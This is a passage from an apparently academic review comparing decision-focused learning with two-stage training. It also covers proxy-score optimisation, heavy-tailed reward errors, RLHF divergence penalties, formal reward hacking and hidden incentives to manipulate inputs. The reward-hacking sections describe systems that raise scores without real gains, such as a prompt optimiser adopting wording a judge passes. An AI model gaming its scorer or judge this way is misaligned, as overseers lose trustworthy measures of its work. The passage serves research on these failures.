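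The direction of the error matters as well as its size. Lan and colleagues identify model errors that barely affect the decision. In the shop example, real demand might have slightly fatter tails than a bell curve but still be symmetric. The model is wrong, but the mean and median of demand coincide, so the average of past demand still approaches the right order. So an engineer who finds that a forecaster misfits the data also needs to check whether the misfit changes any decisions.

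### Large networks and incomplete targets

These theorems don't carry over directly to large neural networks. The basic version of the 2023 result requires a single best setting of the parameters, which means the model can have no more parameters than there are decision variables. The shop has one parameter and one decision variable, but a neural forecaster for 40 roads may have millions of parameters, and many settings of them give the same forecasts.

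The reasoning behind the theorems may apply to large networks better than the theorems themselves do. A large network can represent many more relationships than a straight line can, so it is less likely to be badly misspecified, which should favour fixed targets when labels are plentiful. Hu and colleagues' results with a flexible model are consistent with this, though they tested it only on a small artificial problem.

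A flexible model cannot make up for a target that leaves out information needed for the decision. Liu shows that when costs are linear and the constraints are known, the expected cost of each option is enough to find the best decision. In other problems, expected values are not enough. For example, if the shop buys an item for 3 and sells it for 10, and unsold stock is worthless, it should order enough to cover demand on 70% of days, so a perfect forecast of average demand would usually give the wrong order. Liu also describes problems with several products in which no single set of demand forecasts leads to the best decision, so the planner needs to know the full range of possible demands.

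Relevance labels for retrieval are incomplete in a similar way, because they don't record whether the language model could already answer the question without the passage. A larger retriever trained on the same labels would still lack that information, which is a reason to train on the system's score however good the retriever is.

### Scarce labels and shifting data

When labels are expensive, engineers can collect only those that could change the decision and still train on an ordinary fixed target. Liu describes a method that puts a margin of uncertainty around each forecast. If every set of costs within the margin leads to the same decision, another label for that case cannot change what the planner does, so the method doesn't collect one.

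Choosing data this way can also correct the decisions from least squares. In the five-case example, fitting only the four cases near the switching point gives the line 0.8x − 1.2, which crosses zero at 1.5. This gives the correct decision in all five cases, including the one left out. A straight line is still the wrong model for the whole range, but it is accurate enough where the decision changes.

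For the same reason, two-stage training of a wrong model is sensitive to which inputs are common. If the last case were at x = 5 instead of 20, with the same gain of 1, the least-squares line would cross zero at about x = 1.76 and make no mistakes. The two data sets have the same relationship between x and the gain and differ only in their mix of inputs. Training on decisions has its own weakness here, because the five cases don't determine where between 1 and 2 the decision should switch. A line that crosses zero at x = 1.94 would wrongly decline a new case at x = 1.7 if the true switch were at 1.5.

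Standard measures of how far data have shifted can be misleading in this setting. In Liu's two-route example, adding 5 to the recorded costs in a region where the other route is already better changes the data greatly but leaves the best decision unchanged. Liu describes a 2026 alternative that measures the regret from planning with costs from one distribution when the actual costs come from another, after pairing the two as favourably as possible. For linear problems, the error in estimating it doesn't grow with the number of uncertain costs, as it typically does for standard measures.

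Such a measure can show whether a known shift matters, but it doesn't guarantee that a component will perform well under one. The theorems above assume independent records from a single distribution. Liu notes that most analyses of decision-focused learning also cover a single decision. Liu lists repeated decisions, where today's choice affects tomorrow's data, among the open problems.

### Intermediate labels and very rare failures

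A different argument for fixed targets comes from safety testing. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, compares two designs for a self-driving car. One is a single network trained to turn camera and radar data into steering and speed commands. The other has separate modules for tasks such as detecting vehicles, each trained on its own labels.

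If the car may fail only once in a billion cases, anyone who tests it as a whole needs on the order of a billion cases just to check that it meets the standard. Separate modules can reduce this number when an accident requires several of them to fail at once. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call one failure c-approximately independent of others if the others make it at most c times as likely. For T such failures,

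probability that all happen together ≤ c^T × (product of their separate probabilities).

Suppose there are three modules and c is 1.1. By their bound, about 16 million test cases with no module failures would show, with 95% confidence, that each module fails less than once in a million cases. The chance that all three fail together would then be below about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Establishing this by testing only for joint failures would take about 9 × 10¹⁸ cases by the same bound. In general, if m cases are enough for each of T modules, testing the whole system takes on the order of m^T cases, which grows exponentially with T.

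The argument depends almost entirely on c. Suppose heavy snow blinds both the camera and the radar, so that the radar fails in 10% of the cases in which the camera does. Then c is 100,000, and the two fail together once in 10 million cases instead of once in a trillion. Checking that c is small is hard, because it requires many cases in which a module has failed. The bound for the whole car also has a term for accidents in which every module worked properly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that this term is close to zero, and they report no experiments.

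The result transfers poorly to a system such as a retriever followed by a language model. A failure of either one can spoil the answer, so their failure rates don't multiply. The proof also concerns testing more than training. Engineers could train modules on the system's score and still use intermediate labels to test each one separately.

### Training modules together from scratch

Joint training can also fail because gradient descent doesn't find a good solution, even when one exists and the data are sufficient. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) showed this with small networks. Each module had 94 adjustable weights and had to reproduce its input, one of ten symbols, after passing it through only four units. A single module learned this easily. Each module added to the chain made training take roughly ten times as long, and with five modules, eight of ten runs hadn't succeeded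 after a billion gradient computations.

Glasmachers then attached the same modules to a standard network for recognising handwritten digits. By itself, the network was about 99.3% accurate. With two modules attached, the system learned to recognise all ten digits in only three of ten runs, and with four, learning failed entirely. His explanation is that each module's gradient passes through the others, so it gives little useful direction until some of them already work.

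In another experiment, one module learned to predict how a robot's moves changed its position, and a second used these predictions to plan five moves. When trained together, the modules learned to reach the goal in 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, the robot learned to turn on the spot, which avoided penalties. Each module learned reliably when trained alone, and Glasmachers suggests training them in two stages, first the prediction module on random moves and then the planner.

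He calls the examples "somewhat contrived", and all of them involve modules that start from random weights. He also found that a module could learn when the others were already trained and held fixed. That setup is much closer to training a new retriever for a pretrained language model, so the digit experiments are weak evidence against using the system's score there. The robot experiment may be more relevant to modern systems because the first module learned only from moves that the second chose. A reward model trained on answers from the current policy has a similar dependence, and pretraining both models doesn't remove it.

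### Predictions that experiments can test

The theory makes several predictions about what experimenters should find when they vary the model, the data or the target:

- With a correct model and linear costs, two-stage training should have lower regret, and its relative advantage should grow with the number of records. If near-ties are as common as in Hu and colleagues' example, a thousand times as much data should increase the ratio between the two regrets about tenfold.
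- With a slightly wrong model, two-stage training should win on small samples and lose on large ones. Halving the model's error should roughly quadruple the sample size at which the methods are level.
- Replacing a straight-line model with a flexible one should shrink or reverse the advantage of decision-focused learning, provided there are enough labels to train the flexible model.
- If the model is wrong in a way that doesn't move the best decision, as with slightly fatter but symmetric tails, the regret of two-stage training should still fall towards zero.
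- Adding records far from the switching point should help least squares when the model is correct and may harm its decisions when the model is wrong.
- If the target leaves out something the decision needs, two-stage training should remain worse even with a very large model and unlimited labels.
- Joint training should fail much less often when the components are already trained than when they start from random weights, except where one component determines what data the other receives.

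## Theory of when optimising the system's score goes wrong

The theory so far assumes that the system's score is the quantity people care about. This is nearly true of regret computed from true travel times, but not of a grade from an automatic judge. When the score is a proxy, optimising it harder may improve true quality less than it improves the score, or may make the system worse. Which happens depends on how the score's errors relate to true quality.

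### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

Suppose an engineer chooses among 100 retrievers whose true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With perfect measurement, the expected value of the best one would be 2.51 above the average. Instead, the engineer sees each true value plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1 + σ²), so the top score averages 2.51 × √(1 + σ²). Only a share 1/(1 + σ²) of that is true value, and the rest is luck. The winner's expected true value is therefore

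2.51 / √(1 + σ²),

which is 1.77 when σ is 1 and 1.12 when σ is 2. In the second case the winner's score averages 5.61, so four-fifths of its apparent advantage is luck.

Selecting from more candidates still helps here, but less than it would with a perfect score. When σ is 2, the winner's expected true value rises from 0.69 with 10 candidates to 1.72 with 10,000. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an error that is the same for every candidate does no harm, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

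### Rare, very large errors

Now suppose the score is exact for 999 candidates in 1,000, but a fault in the scorer adds a bonus of at least 100 to the remaining one. Bonuses twice as large are half as common, and their size has no upper limit. The table gives the winner's expected true value under this scorer and the two noisy ones.

| Candidates | Normal noise, σ = 1 | Normal noise, σ = 2 | Rare large errors |
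|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.69 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.12 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.45 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.72 | 0.00 |

The faulty scorer is the best of the three for choosing among 10 or 100 candidates. With 1,000 candidates, at least one probably has a bonus, and with 10,000 this is almost certain. The winner is then the candidate with the largest bonus, whose true value is only average. An engineer who checked the scorer on 300 candidates would find no fault about three times in four.

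These errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning the chance of an error above a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as the size increases. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of the result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that the error is independent of true value and has a much heavier tail. If a system keeps only outputs that score above a threshold, their average true value approaches the average for all outputs as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the kept outputs rises without limit. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises related work in which optimisation remains useful when the true goal has a heavier tail than the error.

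Heavy tails also weaken the usual safeguard in RLHF, the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Developers normally measure how far the new policy has moved by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting model, averaged over the new policy's outputs.

Suppose the starting model's outputs score above t with probability 1/t³ when t is large. A policy can raise its average score by about 10 by scoring above 1,000 in one output out of 100, at a KL divergence of 0.15. Scoring above a million in one output out of 100,000 raises the average by the same amount, at a divergence of only 0.0003. Either way, nearly all outputs are unchanged, so true quality hardly changes. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would require a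 divergence of at least 50.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy can reach any chosen average score with a divergence from that model arbitrarily close to zero. Training may not find such a policy. They also tested two open reward models and found the scores broadly consistent with light tails. In one of these models, they searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in reward.

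A developer can rule out the problem by capping the score, but the cap may introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program, where a capped reward would not train the program to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

Another option is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the Rényi divergence, one version of which takes the logarithm of the average probability ratio instead of the average of the logarithms. By that measure, the two policies above have divergences of about 11.5 and 18.4, so the rarer exploit now gets the larger penalty. The paper proves that limiting this divergence also limits the average proxy score for a family of distributions that includes some heavy-tailed ones, but this doesn't guarantee that true quality improves.

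Picking the best of n outputs gives some protection against exploits, because it can make an output at most n times as likely as before. With 100 candidates, an exploit that the model produces once in a billion outputs would still be picked less than once in 10 million times.

### Behaviour that trades quality for score

True quality can also fall when every score lies between 0 and 1, so that no error can be very large. Wahi works through a system with five possible outputs:

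| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The scorer ranks the three common outputs correctly and overrates the two rare ones. If the system draws one output, the average true reward is 0.31. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight draws raises it to 0.68, mainly because it finds output c more often. With 100 draws the average true reward falls to 0.29, slightly below that of a single draw, and with 1,000 it is about 0.10. The average score rises with each increase in draws, from 0.30 to 0.78, 0.95 and almost 1.

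The decline can also come early. In a second version, the scorer gives 0.90 to output a, which is worthless and makes up half of all outputs. Choosing the higher-scoring of two draws then cuts the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.18.

Distance from the starting model is a poor guide to this kind of risk. Suppose the starting model produces three equally good outputs with equal probability, and a scorer overrates the second by 1 point. A policy that produces them 70%, 15% and 15% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.28 from the starting model, and the average overestimate falls from 0.33 to 0.15. A policy with probabilities of 33%, 40% and 27% has a divergence of only 0.013, but the average overestimate rises to 0.40. Wahi notes that limiting the divergence still caps the change in the average overestimate. If the scorer's errors lie between −1 and 1, a divergence of 0.02 allows a change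 of at most 0.2.

The scorer's errors here depend on which output the system produces, whereas the noise in the retriever example was independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why true quality has fallen in experiments with reward models whose scores look light-tailed. They add that errors can be harmful even if they average zero at every level of true quality.

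In their example, true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact except for outputs with true values between −1 and 1, which receive normal noise with a variance of 4. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from the noisy middle range, so the average true value of the selected outputs cannot keep rising. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0. With their numbers the limit is 1, the top of the noisy range, but the gains stop either way.)

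A reward model may look good on ordinary answers and still do harm under strong optimisation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a case where RLHF lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward appeared to predict acceptability during training. As the penalty for moving away from the starting model weakens, the spurious part of the reward can come to dominate the choice of answers.

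### When a proxy can never mislead

It would be useful to have a proxy for which a higher score could never mean a worse result. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a proxy exists. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. In symbols, with J for expected total reward, there are policies π and π′ such that

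J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*. It may still miss a difference between two policies, but it never reverses one.

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the robot's owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable over the eight possible choices of rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

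The two-room proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time, while another never cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 50% of the time. The proxy values them at 0.4 and 0.5, but their true values are 1.4 and 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every pair of policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, and stochastic policies can vary these frequencies slightly in every direction. So unless one of these conditions holds, some small change in the policy raises one reward and lowers the other.

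Considering only policies that are close to optimal or nearly deterministic doesn't help, because they can still vary slightly in every direction. A finite set of policies is different because the proxy only has to get a limited number of comparisons right. For example, eight finished candidates form only 28 pairs. Skalse and colleagues prove that every finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

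*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by excluding sets of policies that differ along a single line, such as robots that clean only the attic but differ in how often they do it. Any reward that distinguishes such policies ranks them in either the true order or its exact reverse. Even with the correction, the theorem shows only that an unhackable proxy exists. An engineer would need to know the true ranking to check whether a particular score is unhackable.

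The guarantee also doesn't carry over to a *world model*, a learned simulator of how the environment responds to actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that for some finite sets of policies, every simulator that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the real environment reverses at least one comparison between policies. If an engineer computes the system score in a learned simulator, limiting the choice to a short list of candidates therefore gives less protection than the reward theorem suggests.

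However, a hackable proxy may never cause trouble in practice. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", since one misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if training never produces either policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes a similar objection. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less demanding test, which compares only the policy that maximises the proxy with a trusted reference policy. Hacking occurs if the optimised policy scores higher than the reference on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

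The outcome also depends on how strong the optimiser is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising any proxy that carries only a modest amount of information about the true goal. But it also proves that maximising some of these proxies improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

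### Changing the inputs instead of improving the predictions

A component can also raise its score by making its future task easier. Suppose a navigation service scores its forecaster only on trips that passengers take. If the forecaster overstates the travel time on an unpredictable road, the planner avoids that road, and the remaining trips are easier to forecast. The score is accurate for those trips, but the forecaster's own forecasts influenced which trips were scored.

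*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when training produces such behaviour. It defines an incentive for a behaviour as *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. A present incentive is *hidden* if the learner would not adopt the behaviour more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive while the score stays the same.

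In the simplest experiment, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero gives an average squared error of 2 per step. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds 0.25 to its error but removes the error on the first, for a total of 1.25.

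Ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to do this, because its gradient includes only a prediction's effect on the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many models in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. A model that happened to predict above 0.5 had an easier task on the next step, so the outer loop was more likely to copy it. With large populations, the models often learned to manipulate the first number.

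A second experiment used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point immediately and gains one point on the next step. An agent trained only for immediate reward should therefore always defect, and agents without the outer loop did so when trained with a standard policy-gradient method. With the outer loop, many learned to cooperate, which shows that they were pursuing a future benefit that their designers had tried to exclude.

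Persistent cooperation can also arise without an outer loop, as it did in three of five runs with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action. An agent that usually repeats its last move tends to be cooperating again when the reward for its previous cooperation arrives, so Q-learning can credit the current move with the benefit of the previous one.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and users become more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interests them. The outer loop compared 20 recommenders by how accurately they predicted clicks. It improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Above 60% accuracy, these changes were larger than under ordinary training at the same accuracy. The simulation's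 rules guaranteed some change in the users, so the result is about how much extra change the outer loop caused.

A proposed remedy was to move each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefited from any manipulation. This mostly worked in the two simple tests but not in the recommender simulation.

Choosing among finished components can create the same incentive. If an engineer runs each candidate forecaster live for a month and keeps the one with the best results, this favours candidates that made their own later trips easier. Testing every candidate on the same stored trips avoids this, because no candidate can affect the trips it is tested on.

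### Scorers that stay fixed and scorers that adapt

Wahi distinguishes three processes that can exploit a scorer's errors:

- **Selection under a fixed scorer.** A system draws several outputs and returns the one with the highest score. Nothing learns, but drawing more outputs makes it easier to find one that the scorer overrates.
- **Repeated adaptation to a fixed scorer.** Training changes the component's parameters or its written instructions after each round, so an exploit found in one round carries over to the next.
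- **Co-adaptation.** Developers also revise the scorer in response to what the component does, and the component then adapts to the revised scorer.

Wahi reports an example of the second process in an automated search for better prompts. One revision adopted vocabulary that a judge model was more likely to pass, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's actual task was identifying defects, and its precision at that did not improve. The judge would probably have passed the same wording on new cases. New test cases can show that a component has memorised old ones, but finding a flaw in the judge requires an independent evaluator.

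Developers can try to fix a scorer's errors by revising it, for example by refitting a reward model to answers from the current policy. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that co-adaptation of the scorer and the policy often stabilises blind spots instead of removing them. This claim is part of a hypothesis that they do not prove.

If the people who compare answers rarely check long ones carefully, a policy may learn to write long answers with hidden mistakes. New labels from the same people would then teach the revised reward model to score those answers highly too. A revision helps if it adds information the old scorer lacked, such as labels from experts who check each claim. When a scorer and a component both learn to raise a shared score, they may even develop a code that only they can use.

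### Fixed targets on the same terms

Training on fixed targets has some of the same problems. An engineer who picks the best of 100 forecasters by their error on stored trips will also overestimate the winner's accuracy. A broken sensor that records a 10-minute trip as 10,000 minutes can ruin a least-squares fit, much as a rare scoring fault can ruin selection. A forecaster trained for a long time can also fit the errors in the records.

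A component trained on a stored record cannot change that record, so the incentive that Krueger and colleagues describe is absent. For example, a forecaster trained on last March's travel times cannot make last March more predictable. The best possible result is also known in advance, because a forecaster with zero training error reproduces the recorded times, including any mistakes in them. By contrast, the output that maximises a judge's score may be something nobody has ever seen.

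This protection lasts only while the data don't depend on the component. If a navigation service retrains its forecaster each month on trips chosen partly using its own forecasts, the target is fixed within each month but can change between months.

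## Experiments with decision problems, simulators and retrieval

Most experiments on decision-focused learning use artificial planning problems, because the experimenter can then set how badly the forecasting model fits. The usual problem is a 5-by-5 grid of junctions joined by 40 roads. A forecaster predicts the cost of each road from five features, and the planner takes the cheapest route from one corner to the opposite one. Apart from random noise, the true cost of a road is

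(u + 3)^d + 1,

where u is a scaled sum of some of the features and d, the *degree*, is set by hand. When u rises from −1 to 1, the cost rises from 3 to 5 at degree 1 and from 257 to 65,537 at degree 8. The forecaster is normally a straight-line model, so it is correct at degree 1 and increasingly misspecified at higher degrees.

### A benchmark of seven tasks

Mandi and colleagues used this problem and six others to compare two-stage training with ten decision-focused methods: SPO+, two methods that smooth the planner, three that perturb its inputs, and four that teach the forecaster to rank stored solutions correctly. They chose every method's settings, such as the learning rate, by regret on validation data, so even the two-stage forecasters were tuned partly for system performance.

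On the grid, with 1,000 training cases and costs that varied randomly by up to 50%, the results followed the theory closely. At degree 1, two-stage training had the lowest regret, SPO+ was slightly worse and the other nine methods were considerably worse. At degree 2, two-stage training and SPO+ tied for the lowest regret. The best decision-focused methods had lower regret than two-stage training from degree 4 upwards, and at degree 8 nine of the ten did.

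| Task | Forecaster | How two-stage training did |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path on a grid | Straight line | Best at degree 1, among the worst at degree 8 |
| Artificial share portfolio | Straight line | Slightly worse than SPO+ except at degree 1, better than four other methods |
| Shortest path on terrain maps | Convolutional network | Worst of the methods tested |
| Scheduling jobs by electricity price | Straight line | Worse than SPO+, better than two of the ranking methods |
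| Knapsack | Straight line | Worse than SPO+ at all three capacities |
| Matching articles that cite each other | Network with one hidden layer | Close to most methods in two of three versions |

The seventh task had no two-stage entry because its records contain only the best decisions, not the values behind them. In the matching task, every method's regret was above 80% of the best possible result, so none had learned to do it well. The four methods that did worse than two-stage training on the portfolio task all came from research on problems with linear constraints, but this task has a curved limit on risk. A decision-focused method that doesn't suit the planner can therefore do worse than training with squared error.

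The results on the terrain maps fit the theory less well. The maps come from the video game *Warcraft II*, and the forecaster is a network that predicts the cost of crossing each square from an image of the map. In theory, a flexible model like this should benefit less from training on the system's score, but two-stage training did much worse than every decision-focused method, and its regret grew with the size of the map.

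Mandi and colleagues explain that a larger map offers more chances for an error to change the route. If each square's error had an independent 0.1% chance of changing the route, the route would change on 13% of maps with 144 squares and 59% of maps with 900. The best route across the larger map may use only about 30 of its squares, but squared error counts all 900 equally. This looks like target mismatch in a flexible model, but it isn't a clean test of flexibility because nobody trained a linear model on the same maps.

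The advantage also requires a lot of computation. In the scheduling task, SPO+ and the three perturbation methods took almost 100 times as long per pass through the data as two-stage training. The four ranking methods were much faster than that because they reused stored solutions and called the planner for only 5% of the examples.

### Misspecification, noise and new destinations

The tests of PEAR by Lee and colleagues used the same grid without noise. The table adds lower degrees to the results described earlier for the most nonlinear costs (degree 8). It gives regret as a percentage of the best possible cost, on the trip used in training and on a trip in another direction.

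| Degree | Squared error, same trip | SPO+, same trip | PEAR, same trip | Squared error, new trip | SPO+, new trip | PEAR, new trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 9.38 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 1.97 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 1.95 | 22.14 | 3.63 |
| 6 | 6.56 | 2.28 | 2.14 | 6.53 | 29.03 | 7.07 |
| 8 | 15.43 | 4.40 | 4.25 | 14.00 | 43.40 | 21.42 |

On the trip used in training, squared error and SPO+ have about the same regret at degree 2, given the variation between runs. By degree 8, squared error has 3.5 times as much regret as SPO+. The number of records was the same throughout, so the growing gap comes from target mismatch.

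Results with added noise support this interpretation. At degree 8, Lee and colleagues multiplied each cost by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. Regret rose from 15.4% to 20.7% with squared error and from 4.4% to 10.5% with SPO+, so the gap between them stayed at 10 to 11 percentage points. No forecaster can predict the noise, so it adds a similar amount of regret to both, and the remaining gap comes from fitting a straight line to a curve.

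The new trip reverses the ranking even at degree 2, where the straight line is nearly right. SPO+ went from 0.12% to 9.38%, while squared error stayed at 0.14%. Training on decisions doesn't reward accuracy on roads that the best routes never use, but another trip may depend on those roads.

In the knapsack task, Lee and colleagues trained the forecasters with room for half of the total weight. SPO+ still had lower regret than squared error at every degree when the capacity fell to 30%, but higher regret at every degree when it rose to 90%. A planner with 90% capacity has to pick out the few items not worth taking, and training at 50% barely penalized errors in ranking the poor items against each other. PEAR, which penalizes some of the error that regret ignores, matched squared error at degree 2 and had lower regret than both other methods at higher degrees.

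An engineer who knows the future tasks can train one forecaster on all of them. Mandi and colleagues report that Tang and Khalil did this and that the benefit was largest when training data were scarce. This training doesn't prepare the forecaster for unanticipated tasks.

### A better loss or a better forecaster

DFF, Yang and colleagues' method with a percentage cap, multiplies each forecast by a learned factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is the cap. Forecaster A's predictions of 12.5 and 11.5 minutes need little adjustment to put the routes in the right order. A cap of 5% is enough, because DFF could then lower the first forecast to 11.875 minutes and raise the second to 12.075. A cap below about 4.2% would be too tight.

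Yang and colleagues compared DFF with three kinds of forecaster, each trained on squared error and on a decision loss. They used two artificial data sets for a routing problem and two for a portfolio problem. They measured regret as a percentage of the best possible result.

| Forecaster and training | Routing 1 | Routing 2 | Portfolio 1 | Portfolio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, squared error | 6.24 | 8.70 | 23.21 | 35.69 |
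| Random forest, decision loss | 5.99 | 8.49 | 22.50 | 34.50 |
| Boosted trees, squared error | 5.26 | 5.75 | 16.44 | 16.38 |
| Boosted trees, decision loss | 5.86 | 8.32 | 16.56 | 17.87 |
| Neural network, squared error | 5.06 | 9.44 | 14.46 | 21.98 |
| Neural network, SPO+ | 4.63 | 9.43 | 14.74 | 23.55 |
| Boosted trees in two folds, squared error | 4.49 | 4.88 | 16.08 | 15.92 |
| The same trees with DFF | 4.39 | 4.81 | 15.97 | 15.91 |

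Decision training helped in six of the twelve direct comparisons. It always helped the random forest and never helped the boosted trees. It helped the neural network only on the routing problems, where one of the two gains was 0.01 points. The choice of forecaster mattered more. For example, replacing the neural network with boosted trees on the second routing data set cut regret from 9.44% to 5.75% without changing the loss. Replacing the random forest with boosted trees on the second portfolio set more than halved regret.

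DFF reduced regret relative to its starting forecaster on all four data sets, but by at most 0.11 percentage points. On the first routing set, its regret was 4.39%, compared with 5.26% for ordinary boosted trees. Most of that difference comes from splitting the data into two folds, which reduced regret to 4.49% with squared error alone, so the two-fold trees are the fair baseline.

The gains were larger with real data. The ride-hailing company DiDi divides a subsidy budget among 105 cities according to how strongly it expects each city to respond. Yang and colleagues had 102 days of market records. DFF reduced regret from 2.54% to 2.39% when adjusting the company's machine-learned forecaster, and from 2.79% to 2.11% when adjusting a hand-built simulation of the market. In the second case, squared error rose by less than 1%, so the adjusted forecasts remained usable for other purposes. A neural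 network trained with SPO+ had a regret of 2.40%, about the same as DFF with the machine-learned forecaster, but its squared error was four times as large.

Training on the system's score is a natural way to correct a wrong simulation model, and the 24% reduction in regret probably reflects less target mismatch. The experiment doesn't confirm this, because DFF also added learned factors to the simulation. Training the same factors on squared error would separate the two effects.

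Although the method is meant for scarce data, Yang and colleagues didn't vary the number of records. Mandi and colleagues mention a delivery-routing project with fewer than 200 training cases in which decision-focused learning gave no advantage, which its researchers blamed on the shortage of data. That fits the theory, because training on regret extracts less information from each record. But this is only one project, and the main evidence for the prediction that the ranking should change with sample size is the simulations by Hu and colleagues.

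### Skewed costs and bad days

Low average regret may not be enough for a dispatcher who cares mostly about bad days. In *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2026) therefore measured *tail regret*, the average regret in the worst tenth of cases. On the standard data, SPO+ also had lower tail regret than squared error: 0.38 against 0.53 for shortest paths, and 1.61 against 2.30 for knapsacks.

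They then made some roads unreliable by setting their cost to a tenth of its usual value in 80% of cases and three times its usual value in the other 20%. This lowered the roads' average cost but made them occasionally very slow. With this change, SPO+ had about twice the tail regret of squared error, at 11.04 against 5.36. A similar change to the knapsack items gave 20.54 for SPO+ and 10.73 for squared error.

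The paper attributes this to SPO+ giving every case equal weight. But squared error does too, and a small calculation suggests that the shape of SPO+ is partly responsible. Suppose route one always takes 10 minutes. Route two has a base time of 15 minutes, which the same multipliers change to 1.5 minutes on 80% of mornings and 45 on the rest. Its average is 10.2 minutes, so route one is slightly better. If the data don't show which mornings will be bad, least squares predicts 10 and 10.2 minutes and picks route one.

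SPO+ has its lowest average loss when the forecast for route two is 4.25 minutes below the one for route one, which leads to choosing route two. Regret in the worst tenth of mornings is then 35 minutes instead of 8.5. Average regret is also higher, at 7.0 minutes against 6.8, so minimizing regret itself, rather than SPO+ as a substitute, would favor route one. The guarantee for SPO+ assumes that costs vary symmetrically around their mean, and these costs don't.

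The proposed remedy, RESTRO, keeps SPO+ but changes how much each case counts. It finds the loss η that separates the worst tenth of a training batch from the rest, and multiplies the gradient of a case with loss ℓ by

σ(β(ℓ/η − 1)),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry formula and β sets how sharply the weights change. With β = 10, a case at half the threshold gets a weight of less than 1%, a case at the threshold gets 50%, and a case at twice the threshold gets almost 100%. Tail regret fell to 5.07 for the unreliable roads and 8.07 for the knapsacks. The first figure is within the variation between runs of squared error's 5.36, so RESTRO mostly repaired damage that SPO+ had done.

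Tail regret can also give odd results, as an example in the same paper shows. Route A always takes 30 minutes. Route B takes 40, except on one day in ten, when a fast tunnel is open and the trip takes 5. Tail regret is 25 minutes for route A, because of the days when the tunnel would have been better, and 10 for route B. The score therefore favours route B, although it is slower on nine days in ten, on average and in the worst case, so an ambulance service would presumably prefer to score the travel times themselves.

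Mandi and colleagues' scheduling test, which used electricity prices as the costs, suggests that unreliable costs don't always harm SPO+'s performance. SPO+ had slightly lower tail regret than squared error on both the original and the long-tailed data. Training with SPO+ took about 1,100 seconds when the planner solved every problem afresh and 98 seconds when it reused earlier solutions, with almost the same tail regret.

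### How decision training bends the forecasts

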